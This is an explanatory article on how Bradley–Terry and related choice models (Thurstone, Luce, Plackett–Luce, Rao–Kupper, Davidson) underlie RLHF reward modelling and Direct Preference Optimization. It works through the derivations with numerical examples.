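# Bradley–Terry Choice Models and Direct Preference Optimization: What They Assume and Whether It Matters

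## How language models learn from pairwise comparisons

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on records of which of two responses people preferred. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older method that uses the same records. Both methods normally rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which every response has a hidden score and the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one response to the other.

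Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text like that on the internet, which is a different skill from answering questions well. Developers therefore usually train the model on example answers written by people (supervised fine-tuning), and then on preferences. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from people's choices between clips one or two seconds long. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019) extended the method to language models. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts, and Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) used it to turn GPT-3 into the InstructGPT models.

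### Comparing instead of grading

When people grade responses from 1 to 10, one person's 7 may be another person's 5, and the same person's standards may drift over an afternoon. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Ziegler and colleagues also had trouble getting consistent scores in early experiments with text, and found on synthetic tasks that comparisons were almost as useful as numerical scores. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports that its eight participants compared image captions faster than they rated them, and agreed with each other more when comparing.

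However, comparing responses often gives a different result from rating them individually. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that ratings and rankings of the same responses gave contradictory preferences in about 60% of the data. Many of these contradictions involve ties. People tied two responses in 40.8% of cases when rating them and 30.9% when ranking them directly. When the ratings differed, the rankings agreed with them more often than not. Still, a developer who switches between ratings and rankings will end up with different training data.

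A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one of them marked as preferred. The two responses are commonly called "chosen" and "rejected" (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). Stiennon and colleagues print an example of summaries that people compare, based on a post by a 20-year-old Reddit user who is about to go to the beach on a first date and asks for tips. One model's summary mentions the date and the beach and asks what to bring, while another model's summary also mentions cycling and the user's nerves. A labeler who preferred the second would add one row to the dataset, consisting of the post, the chosen summary and the rejected one.

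A row of comparison data doesn't record how much better the chosen response was, or how many other people would have chosen it. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine responses and split each ranking into pairs, which gives six pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. To save money, they had only one contractor label most comparisons.

### From a choice to a probability

People often disagree about which of two responses is better, and a single label doesn't record this. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. People also change their own judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. They were more consistent when they had first called one response much better (73.9%) than when they had called it slightly better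 (58.6%). The sample is small, but the pattern is what one would expect if close judgments are partly random.

Researchers therefore treat a preference as a probability. The preference probability of response A over response B is the chance that a randomly drawn judge prefers A. If it is 0.8, two independently drawn judges agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. By the same calculation, 72.6% agreement would imply a preference probability of about 0.84 if all pairs had the same preference probability, which they surely do not.

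Scores can take any value, but probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, so a model needs a way to convert between them. The usual choice is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A preference probability of 0.8 gives odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and log-odds of about 1.39. A probability of 0.5 gives log-odds of 0, and 0.2 gives about −1.39. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts log-odds back to probabilities, so σ(1.39) is about 0.8 and σ(0) is 0.5.

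Statisticians commonly estimate a preference probability by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the value that makes the observed choices most probable. If eight judges pick A and two pick B, the probability of those ten choices, in the order they came, is p⁸(1 − p)², where p is the probability that a judge picks A. This is highest at p = 0.8, where it equals 0.0067, compared with 0.0010 at p = 0.5 and 0.0043 at p = 0.9. In practice, programs minimise the negative logarithm of this quantity, which gives the same estimate and turns a long product into a sum.

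If only one judge compares a pair and picks A, the same rule gives p = 1, which is implausible. A sensible estimate for that pair has to use data from other pairs, so developers fit one network to all of them at once.

### The two stages of RLHF

In the first stage developers fit a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. Stiennon and colleagues started from their supervised model and added a layer with one output. They read the difference between two rewards as the log-odds that a person prefers the first response. If A has a reward of 1.5 and B a reward of 0.5, the difference is 1 and the predicted preference probability is σ(1), or about 0.73. The loss for one pair is

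loss = −log σ(reward of the preferred response − reward of the rejected response)

The loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31, if the labeler picked A, and −log 0.27, about 1.31, if the labeler picked B. Minimizing the average of this logistic loss over the dataset is maximum likelihood again, with the network's weights in place of p.

The loss depends only on the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change it. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point afterwards by shifting the rewards so that the answers their labelers had written received an average reward of 0.

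The logistic loss is also convex in the reward difference, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. For example, the loss is 2.13 at a difference of −2 and 0.13 at a difference of 2. The line between these points has a height of 1.13 at a difference of 0, where the loss is 0.69. The sigmoid is not convex, since its values at 0 and 4 average 0.74, which is less than its value of 0.88 at 2. The loss is not convex as a function of the network's weights.

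Christiano and colleagues adjusted the Bradley–Terry formula by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time. They reasoned that people make errors at a constant rate, even when one option is much better than the other. With this adjustment, the predicted preference probability never exceeds 0.95. The losses used by Stiennon, Ouyang and their colleagues do not include this adjustment.

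The second stage changes the language model itself, now called the policy. A policy is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. For a prompt that asks for a primary colour, it might assign "red" a probability of 0.5, "blue" 0.3 and "yellow" 0.2. The probability of a longer response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word pieces that make up the text, so a response of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4 has a probability of 0.2. Training starts from a fixed model called the reference policy, which is usually the model produced by supervised fine-tuning.

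The aim is a high average reward, but with a penalty for straying from the reference policy:

objective = average reward − β × KL divergence of the policy from the reference policy

The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference policy's. It is zero when the two policies are identical. If only two responses exist, the reference policy gives each 0.5, and the policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the KL divergence is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. The weight β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for diverging from the reference policy. The table shows the effect of β for a response A with a reward of 1 and a response B with a reward of 0.

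| Policy's probability of A | Average reward | KL divergence | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (same as reference) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

Of these three policies, the middle one is best at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the penalty is so small that always answering A is best.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It makes the policy less likely to collapse onto one kind of answer, and it keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on, since the rewards may mean little for other responses. Ziegler and colleagues measured the trade-off between reward and naturalness in a test where they knew the true reward. Letting the policy move further from the reference policy raised the reward but made the text less natural.

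Text comes in discrete tokens, so developers cannot optimize this objective by differentiating it directly. They use reinforcement learning instead, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, count four networks in this set-up: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model, and a value model that predicts the reward still to come partway through a response.

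### What DPO changes

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, which removes the reward model and the reinforcement learning. They showed that, under the Bradley–Terry formula, the policy's probabilities relative to those of the reference policy can replace the reward. A single supervised loss then trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, much as a classifier learns from labelled examples. DPO needs only two of the four networks used in RLHF with PPO, and in the original version the policy generates no text during training. On sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF with PPO.

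Developers of open models still use DPO. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of two Swiss models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The larger model was trained with DPO on a fixed set of 245,898 preference pairs and then with online DPO, in which the responses are generated by the current version of the model. The smaller one had only the online stage. The average score on the developers' own benchmark suite rose from 49.3% to 54.8% for the smaller model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the larger. *Ministral 3* (2026) also reports online DPO as a last stage, after reinforcement learning.

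Developers have changed how they make the pairs more than they have changed the method. For Apertus, a pool of 24 models wrote the responses for the fixed set, and another model, rather than a person, graded each one from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. The developers took the response with the highest average as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected. People were originally asked to compare responses because they found grading hard, but here the developers derive the comparisons from grades. *Olmo 3* (2025) and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describe pairs with a deliberate gap in quality. For Instella-MoE, the preferred response came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion. Judges would presumably rarely disagree about such pairs, so the preference probabilities would be near 1.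 By contrast, *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes replacing the flat label with a reward model's estimate of the preference probability, so that a 55% favourite counts as only a slight preference.

DPO's loss is derived from the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that people waver and disagree in a particular way. Each response has a single score, and a fixed curve converts the gap between two scores into the probability that one response is preferred to the other. Developers now apply the loss to comparisons from both human contractors and AI graders. Researchers disagree about which of the Bradley–Terry assumptions the loss needs and whether the trained model differs when they are false.

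## What Bradley–Terry and related choice models assume

Bradley and Terry published their model in 1952 for taste tests. Bradley (1982) explains in *Paired Comparisons* that no instrument measures how good a roast tastes, and that tasters judge more easily with only a few samples in front of them. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo seems to have proposed the formula first, in a 1929 paper on chess tournaments.

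The model gives each item a positive number, its worth, and sets

P(A beats B) = worth of A / (worth of A + worth of B)

If A has a worth of 4 and B a worth of 1, A wins 4/(4 + 1) = 80% of the time. An item's score is the logarithm of its worth. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by A's worth gives 1/(1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B))), the sigmoid of the score difference.

Bradley works through a test in which tasters made 372 comparisons among four versions of a product. The second version beat the first 112 times out of 140, and nobody compared the third with the fourth. Maximum likelihood estimates the four versions' worths at about 0.11, 0.52, 0.23 and 0.14, so the third should beat the fourth in 0.23/(0.23 + 0.14), or about 62%, of comparisons. A reward model is likewise used to score responses that nobody has judged. The accuracy of such predictions depends on the assumptions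 behind the formula.

### Thurstone's noisy judge

The oldest account of those assumptions comes from a psychology paper, Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), which considered people comparing handwriting specimens or children's drawings. A person who looks at the same specimen twice will not get quite the same impression each time, so Thurstone treated each impression as a fixed value plus a random deviation. He assumed that the deviations follow a normal distribution and that the person picks whichever specimen makes the better impression at that moment.

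In its general form, Thurstone's law allows some specimens to produce more variable impressions than others. It also allows the deviations of two specimens to be correlated. For example, a judge in a generous mood may overrate both, or a very fine specimen may make its neighbour look worse. But if every pair can have its own correlation, there are always more unknowns than observations. Thurstone listed five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. The simplest, Case V, assumes that impressions of every specimen are equally variable, which Thurstone said "should not be made without experimental test".

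Economists call this kind of model a random utility model. Each option has a fixed score plus random noise, and the person chooses the option with the highest total. McFadden (1972), in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, a working paper published in 1974, applied the idea to choices among several options. The noise can also come from differences between people. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, points out that one person who draws new utilities for every choice produces the same probabilities as a population of people with different but fixed utilities, each of whom chooses once. This matters for preference data because labelers differ from one another and also change their own minds.

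### Deriving Bradley–Terry from Gumbel noise

Bradley–Terry is a random utility model in which the noise on each response is independent and follows the standard Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−e^(−x)). This distribution has one peak, like the normal distribution, but a longer right tail. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) gives a short proof that this noise leads to the Bradley–Terry formula.

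The proof uses the fact that Gumbel noise is minus the logarithm of an exponential waiting time, such as the time until a Geiger counter next clicks. Call the waiting times T_A and T_B, the scores s_A and s_B, and the worths w_A = e^(s_A) and w_B = e^(s_B). The judge picks A if

s_A − log T_A > s_B − log T_B

Taking exponentials of both sides gives w_A/T_A > w_B/T_B, which is the same as

T_A/w_A < T_B/w_B

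Dividing a waiting time by 4 makes the clicks come four times as often. So T_A/w_A is the waiting time for a counter that clicks at rate w_A, and the judge picks A if A's counter clicks first. The probability of this is the chance that A clicks at time t while B is still silent, added up over all t:

∫ w_A e^(−w_A t) × e^(−w_B t) dt = w_A / (w_A + w_B)

where the integral runs from 0 to infinity. With worths of 4 and 1, A's counter clicks four times for every click of B's, so A comes first 80% of the time.

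The derivation assumes that the noise has the same scale for every response. If all the noise is twice as large, the preference probability becomes σ((s_A − s_B)/2), which is the original formula with every score halved. If the noise is larger for some responses than for others, rescaling the scores does not in general recover the original formula.

Fitting Bradley–Terry to pairs doesn't require Gumbel noise, however. It only requires the difference between the two noise terms to follow the logistic distribution, whose cumulative curve is the sigmoid. Yellott shows that other noise distributions also have logistic differences, though none is very natural. Gumbel becomes the only distribution that gives the model's choice probabilities when people choose among three or more options.

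### Deriving Bradley–Terry from Luce's axiom

The psychologist Duncan Luce reached the same formula in 1959 without mentioning noise. Under his choice axiom, the probability of choosing an option from a smaller menu equals its probability on the full menu divided by the total full-menu probability of the options on the smaller menu.

Suppose that 38 people choose among three responses, and 28 pick A, 7 pick B and 3 pick C. If C is removed, the axiom predicts that A will get 28/(28 + 7) = 80% of the choices and B 20%. If A is removed instead, B would get 7/(7 + 3) = 70% against C. In general, if w_A, w_B and w_C are the probabilities of choosing each response from all three, the axiom gives P(A beats B) = w_A/(w_A + w_B), which is the Bradley–Terry formula. Multiplying all three values by the same positive number doesn't change the result, so the counts 28, 7 and 3 work as well as the probabilities.

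The Plackett–Luce model extends the same rule to rankings. The judge picks the best response from the full menu, then the best of those that remain, and so on. The probability of the ranking A, B, C is 28/38 × 7/10, or about 52%. The ranking corresponds to the order in which the counters first click.

Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank several responses and then split each ranking into pairs. The pairs from one ranking aren't independent, since A above B and B above C imply A above C. But under Plackett–Luce, each pair follows Bradley–Terry with the same worths, so splitting the ranking doesn't distort the pair probabilities. Other ranking models don't have this property. Bradley describes one that he and Pendergrass proposed in 1960. Its formula matches a judge who compares all three pairs of items separately and starts again if the results are circular. If A, B and C have worths of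 28, 7 and 3, that judge ranks A above B 84% of the time, compared with 80% when the judge sees only A and B. Fitting Bradley–Terry to pairs cut from these rankings would give scores that are too far apart.

### What follows for three responses

The worths of 28, 7 and 3 also give a prediction for A against C, which is 28/31, or 90.3%. The log-odds show where it comes from. A preference probability of 80% has log-odds of 1.39, and 70% has log-odds of 0.85. Under Bradley–Terry these are score differences, so they add along the chain from A to C. Their sum is 2.23, which converts back to 90.3%. In general, for any three responses,

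log-odds of A over C = log-odds of A over B + log-odds of B over C

This is the additive log-odds condition. If no probability is exactly 0 or 1, a set of pairwise probabilities has Bradley–Terry scores if and only if it satisfies this condition for every three responses.

Thurstone's Case V instead adds distances on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. These are 0.84 for 80% and 0.52 for 70%, and their sum corresponds to 91.4%. The biologist Richard Dawkins proposed another model in 1969. For pairs, it is equivalent to assuming exponentially distributed noise, and it predicts 1 − 2 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 88%. Yellott notes that all three models fitted Dawkins's data very well. It would take thousands of comparisons of A and C to tell Bradley–Terry's 90.3% from Case V's 91.4%, so for most purposes the choice between those two models is a matter of convenience.

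Suppose instead that A beats C only 60% of the time. Most judges still prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, so the majority order is consistent. But the log-odds of A over C are now 0.41 instead of 2.23, and no set of Bradley–Terry scores fits. A program will still return scores. If each pair is compared equally often, maximum likelihood gives 67% for A over B, 57% for B over C and 73% for A over C, each 13 percentage points from the observed figure.

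Changing the curve wouldn't help either, because in any score model the preference probability increases with the score difference, and the difference between A and C is larger than the one between A and B. So A must beat C at least 80% of the time. This requirement is called strong stochastic transitivity. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C. An observed rate of 85% for A over C would satisfy this requirement but still contradict Bradley–Terry.

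A figure of 60% can arise even when every judge is rational. Suppose ten judges have fixed rankings of three responses. Five rank them A, B, C, two rank them C, A, B, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them A, C, B. Eight judges prefer A to B, seven prefer B to C, and six prefer A to C. Each judge is consistent, but no single set of scores describes the group. McFadden's general test is whether some mixture of the six possible rankings produces the observed probabilities, and Bradley–Terry is much more restrictive than that.

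Similar responses cause a milder version of the problem. Let B be a copy of A with a spelling mistake, and let C be a quite different answer that 30% of judges prefer to B. Perhaps 80% of judges pick A over B, because some miss the mistake and guess. Few judges who preferred C to B would change their minds over one misspelled word, so A might beat C about 72% of the time, whereas Bradley–Terry predicts 90%. The comparison of A and B contains very little noise, because a judge's opinion of the shared content cancels out, so a tiny difference in quality can produce a clear majority. Bradley–Terry assumes the same noise in every comparison, so under the model that majority implies a large difference in quality.

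Thurstone's general law allows A to beat C 72% of the time, because the noise can differ from pair to pair, but it doesn't allow 60%. The standard deviation of the noise between A and C is at most the sum of the standard deviations for the other two pairs, so A's win rate over C can't fall below the smaller of the other two rates, which is 70% here. The table compares the models on pairs.

| Assumption | Bradley–Terry | Thurstone's Case V | Thurstone's general law |
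|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed score per response | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What adds along a chain | Log-odds | Distances on the normal curve | Neither |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Equal noise for all pairs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judges must pick a winner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adding a constant to all scores changes nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three also ignore the order in which the judge sees the responses. Bradley describes an extension that multiplies the odds of the response in one position by a constant, which is the same as adding a constant to its log-odds. Developers often show half the pairs in each order to cancel such effects, but Bradley notes that the cancellation isn't exact under these models. For example, suppose A would beat B 80% of the time with no order effect, and the response shown first gains 0.5 in log-odds. A then wins 86.8% of the time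 when it comes first and 70.8% when it comes second. The average is 78.8%, so the remaining error is small, at least for an effect of this size.

None of this can be tested with only two responses to a prompt. Any preference probability between 0 and 1 corresponds to some score difference, so Bradley–Terry fits a single pair perfectly. Bradley's test of fit has (t − 1)(t − 2)/2 degrees of freedom when judges compare all pairs of t items, which is 0 for two items, 1 for three and 3 for four. The taste test above, with one pair missing, had two degrees of freedom and a test statistic of 2.02. Chance alone would produce 2 on average, so the result was no reason to doubt the model. Bradley reports that the model usually fitted well in food and consumer testing. When it didn't, one or more of the products often had a characteristic that the others lacked. Versions of a food product are presumably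 more alike than answers to an open-ended question, so these results are weak evidence about language models.

### Red buses and blue buses

The best-known objection to Luce's axiom concerns menus with more than two options. Under the axiom, the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Bierlaire gives the standard example in *Nested logit models*. Travellers can go by car or by bus, both take equally long, and half the travellers choose each. The bus company then offers a choice of red and blue buses that are otherwise identical. Luce's axiom keeps the odds between the car and each kind of bus at 1 to 1, so each of the three options gets a third of the travellers. This implies that a sixth of all travellers switch from car to bus because the buses now come in two colours. One would expect the drivers to keep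 driving and the bus passengers to split evenly, giving 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each kind of bus.

McFadden makes the same point with a pony and two bicycles of different colours, and credits the objection to the economist Gérard Debreu, who raised it in 1960. Switching from Gumbel to normal noise doesn't solve the problem, because if the three options have equal scores and independent noise of the same kind, each still wins a third of the time by symmetry. The solution is to correlate the noise of similar options, so that a traveller who dislikes red buses dislikes blue ones too. Wise and Hausman (1978) proposed a workable model of this kind in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, because they considered independence of irrelevant alternatives "quite unrealistic in many choice situations".

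Copying every option the same number of times is much less troubling than copying just one. Yellott imagines someone choosing between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk. If the person is instead offered ten identical servings of each, the chance that they take coffee should stay the same. Among models with independent noise of a common shape, only those with Gumbel noise guarantee this. This is a reasonable argument for the Gumbel distribution, but it doesn't apply when only one option is copied, which is where Luce's axiom goes wrong.

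The bus problem disappears when people only ever choose between two options. Travellers offered the car and a red bus split evenly, as do those offered the car and a blue bus, or a red bus and a blue one. Equal Bradley–Terry scores fit all three of these comparisons exactly, even though the same scores give the wrong answer for the menu of three. Independence of irrelevant alternatives is a claim about what happens when the menu grows, and a judge who sees two responses has nothing else on the menu. The distinction also appears in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*. According to *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, Luce's original axiom requires data on all possible menus, while for pairs the corresponding condition is a product rule that Luce and Suppes published in 1965. The product rule is the additive log-odds condition in another form:

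P(A beats B) × P(B beats C) × P(C beats A) = P(B beats A) × P(C beats B) × P(A beats C)

Bradley–Terry implies that, for any three responses A, B and C, P(A≻B) × P(B≻C) × P(C≻A) = P(B≻A) × P(C≻B) × P(A≻C), where P(A≻B) is the probability that A is preferred to B. If A is preferred to B 80% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and A to C 90.3% of the time, both sides equal about 0.054. If A is instead preferred to C 60% of the time, the left side is 0.224 and the right side is 0.036, so Bradley–Terry can't fit all three preferences exactly.

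Similar responses cause more trouble for rankings than for pairs, because a labeler chooses first place from all the responses at once. Suppose a labeler ranks one unusual response and two near copies of another, all equally good on average. Plackett–Luce predicts that the unusual one will come first a third of the time, but the true figure may be close to half. Developers make this assumption when they fit Plackett–Luce to whole rankings. They avoid it if they collect separate pairs, although similar responses can also distort the scores from pairs, as the spelling mistake example shows.

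### Who the annotators would have to be

Reward models apply all this to people who compare answers to prompts. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out what one would have to believe about these annotators:

- Each response to a prompt has a fixed utility, which is the same for everyone.
- Each annotator adds a personal bias to the utility of each response and always picks the response with the higher total.
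- The difference between the annotator's two biases follows the standard logistic distribution, independently for all prompts and responses.

Suppose response A has a utility of 2 and response B a utility of 1. An annotator picks B only if their bias towards B exceeds their bias towards A by more than 1. If the difference between the biases follows a logistic distribution, this happens with probability 27%, so the annotator picks A with probability 73%. Thurstone's model assumes a normal distribution instead.

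The logistic assumption is consistent across pairs if an annotator's biases towards A, B and C are independent Gumbel variables with the same scale, because the difference between any two of them is then logistic. Sun and colleagues raise a possible inconsistency because the bias difference between A and C is the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C, and the sum of two independent logistic variables is not logistic. But these two differences aren't independent, since both involve the bias towards B.

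The assumption that annotators always pick the same way is literally false, since participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* often changed their choices after three days. This matters little, because McFadden's argument gives the same formula whether the noise comes from differences between people or from changes within one person. Sun and colleagues also note that one can derive the model whether annotators' choices are fixed or random.

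The assumption of equal and independent biases is harder to defend. An annotator who dislikes long answers will mark down two long answers together, so comparing them involves less noise than comparing a long answer with a short one. Correlations matter only when some pairs of responses are more correlated than others, because a bias that affects all responses equally, such as the generous mood Thurstone describes, cancels out. Yellott proves this for the normal model and notes that the argument holds more generally.

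Even when the noise is equal within each prompt, its size affects what the scores mean. If two answers to a factual question differ by 2 in utility and the noise has a scale of 1, the better one wins 88% of the time. If two poems also differ by 2, but the noise has a scale of 2 because judges disagree more about poetry, the better poem wins 73% of the time, and a fitted model will give the poems a score difference of 1. It is impossible to tell from the comparisons alone whether the score difference is small because the poems are close in quality or because judges' tastes vary widely.

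Pooling judges can hide differences between them, as an example from Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper shows. Two judges tasted roast pork from pigs on three diets, and each compared every pair of diets five times. The first judge chose pork from the first diet in 1 of its 10 comparisons, and the second judge chose it in 7 of 10. With the judges pooled, the diets look about equally good (the test statistic for a difference is 1.07, with 2 degrees of freedom). The statistic for disagreement between the judges is about 8.5, also with 2 degrees of freedom. If the judges had the same preferences, a statistic at least this large would occur about once in 70 times, though this figure is rough because there were only 30 comparisons. Still, the pooled scores clearly describe neither judge well.

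Thurstone foresaw this difficulty. He thought it safe to assume that impressions are normally distributed across a group, as long as its members were not "split in some curious way" by their prejudices about certain features of what they were judging. Annotators divided over whether a chatbot should refuse a request, or whether a joke is offensive, seem to be a good example.

### Ties and abstentions

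Bradley–Terry has no outcome for a tie, although people often declare one when they can, as they did in *Peering Through Preferences*. Statisticians have added ties to the model in two ways.

Rao and Kupper (1967) assumed that a judge can't notice very small differences. The judge declares a tie whenever the perceived difference between two items falls below some threshold. If ν is e raised to the power of that threshold, then

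P(A wins) = w_A / (w_A + ν w_B)

which is the same as σ(score difference − log ν). The formula for B is the same with the letters swapped, and the remaining probability goes to ties.

Davidson (1970) wanted ties to leave the odds between winning and losing unchanged, as Luce's axiom requires. In Davidson's model, the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities:

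P(A wins) = w_A / (w_A + w_B + 2ν√(w_A w_B))

P(tie) = 2ν√(w_A w_B) / (w_A + w_B + 2ν√(w_A w_B))

Here ν sets how common ties are, and ν = 0 gives Bradley–Terry. The table shows what each model predicts when A has a worth of 4 and B a worth of 1. It uses ν = 3 for Rao–Kupper and ν = 1 for Davidson, so that two equally good items tie half the time in both.

| Outcome | Bradley–Terry | Rao–Kupper | Davidson |
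|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | 80% | 57% | 44% |
| Tie | – | 35% | 44% |
| B wins | 20% | 8% | 11% |
| A's share of the wins | 80% | 88% | 80% |

The last row shows how the two models differ in principle. Under Davidson's model, someone who discards the ties and fits Bradley–Terry to the rest will recover the right scores. Under Rao–Kupper, the same procedure exaggerates the gap between A and B, because the threshold removes a larger share of B's wins than of A's. In practice, Bradley found that the two models give very similar results, and considered the choice between them a matter of intuitive appeal.

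*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the Bradley–Terry probability in DPO with the Rao–Kupper or Davidson one. As in ordinary DPO, each response gets a score based on the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy give to it, and the difference between the two scores is called the margin. For a pair with a clear winner, the new losses push the margin up, as DPO's logistic loss does. For a tied pair, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of a tie. This loss is lowest when the margin is 0, so training pulls the two scores together.

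Chen and colleagues tested the Rao–Kupper and Davidson losses on translation with a 7-billion-parameter model and on summarisation with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. When they added pairs of nearly equal responses to ordinary DPO, labelling the slightly better response as the winner, the results got worse at almost every level of KL divergence from the reference policy. This agrees with common practice. For example, the developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs whose responses were too similar. Adding the same pairs as ties under the Rao–Kupper and Davidson losses did not cause this drop in quality. Adding the pairs also kept the policy closer to the reference policy, even under ordinary DPO.

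No person had labeled any of these pairs a tie, however. For translation, Chen and colleagues generated 32 versions of each sentence and took the two with the closest automatic quality scores. For summaries, they first trained a model with ordinary DPO and then took the pair with the smallest margin for each prompt, which gave about 14,000 ties. The experiments therefore show that a loss that allows ties can use nearly equal pairs, but not that either formula describes when people declare a tie.

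Both formulas also make the probability of a tie depend only on the difference between the scores, so two equally excellent answers are as likely to tie as two equally useless ones. Neither formula has a separate outcome for abstention. If a judge abstains because they can't follow either of two proofs, recording that as a tie would pull the proofs' scores together, even if one proof is wrong. Some choice theories do treat abstention as a separate outcome, and one argument that DPO doesn't need Bradley–Terry starts from such a theory.

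## How the DPO loss is derived from Bradley–Terry

For any reward, a short formula gives the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective. Rafailov and colleagues solved this formula for the reward in terms of the policy, then fitted that expression to the comparisons.

### The best policy for a given reward

Consider a single prompt. Let r(y) be the reward of response y, π(y) the probability that the policy gives it, and π_ref(y) the probability that the reference policy gives it. The RLHF objective is then

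Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where both sums run over every possible response. The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence. Dividing everything by β, which must be positive, doesn't change which policy is best. Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of e^(r(y)/β), the two sums then combine into one:

−Σ π(y) log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β)) )

This would be minus a KL divergence if the products π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) added up to 1, but in general they don't. Their sum has a name, the partition function:

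Z = Σ π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β)

Dividing each product by Z gives a valid policy:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The original objective equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. Z doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is 0 if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. So π* is the only policy that maximizes the objective. Rafailov and colleagues took this result from earlier work on reinforcement learning.

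As an example, take the prompt that asks for a primary colour, with β = 0.1 and some invented rewards.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | e^(reward/β) | Product | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.179 |
| Blue | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.72 | 0.82 | 0.292 |
| Yellow | 0.2 | 0.2 | 7.39 | 1.48 | 0.529 |

The products add up to Z = 2.79, and dividing each one by Z gives the last column. Blue has a higher reward than red, but its probability falls slightly because yellow's rises so much. In the earlier example of two equally likely responses with rewards of 1 and 0, the formula gives the better response a probability of 73% at β = 1 and 99.995% at β = 0.1.

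The proof assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) calls such a policy tabular, as if the model looked up each response's probability in a table. A real network has far fewer weights than there are prompt–response pairs, so it may be unable to represent π* exactly.

The formula also has little direct use for generating text, because Z is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 responses of exactly 100 tokens. Developers could estimate Z from samples, but this takes a lot of computation.

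### From the policy back to the reward

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

The first term is the implicit reward. It is positive for responses that are more probable under the best policy than under the reference policy, and negative for those that are less probable. For yellow, it is 0.1 × log(0.529/0.2), or 0.097. Adding β log Z, which is 0.103, recovers the reward of 0.2. The implicit rewards of blue and red are −0.003 and −0.103, and adding 0.103 recovers their rewards of 0.1 and 0.

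This step is only algebra, but the logarithm in it comes from the KL penalty. A different penalty would give a different function of the two probabilities.

Under Bradley–Terry, the probability that judges prefer A to B is σ(r(A) − r(B)). Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z, and the subtraction removes it:

P(A beats B) = σ( β log(π*(A)/π_ref(A)) − β log(π*(B)/π_ref(B)) )

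The sum over 10^470 responses no longer appears. In the colour example, yellow's reward and implicit reward are both 0.2 higher than red's, so yellow should win σ(0.2) ≈ 55% of comparisons.

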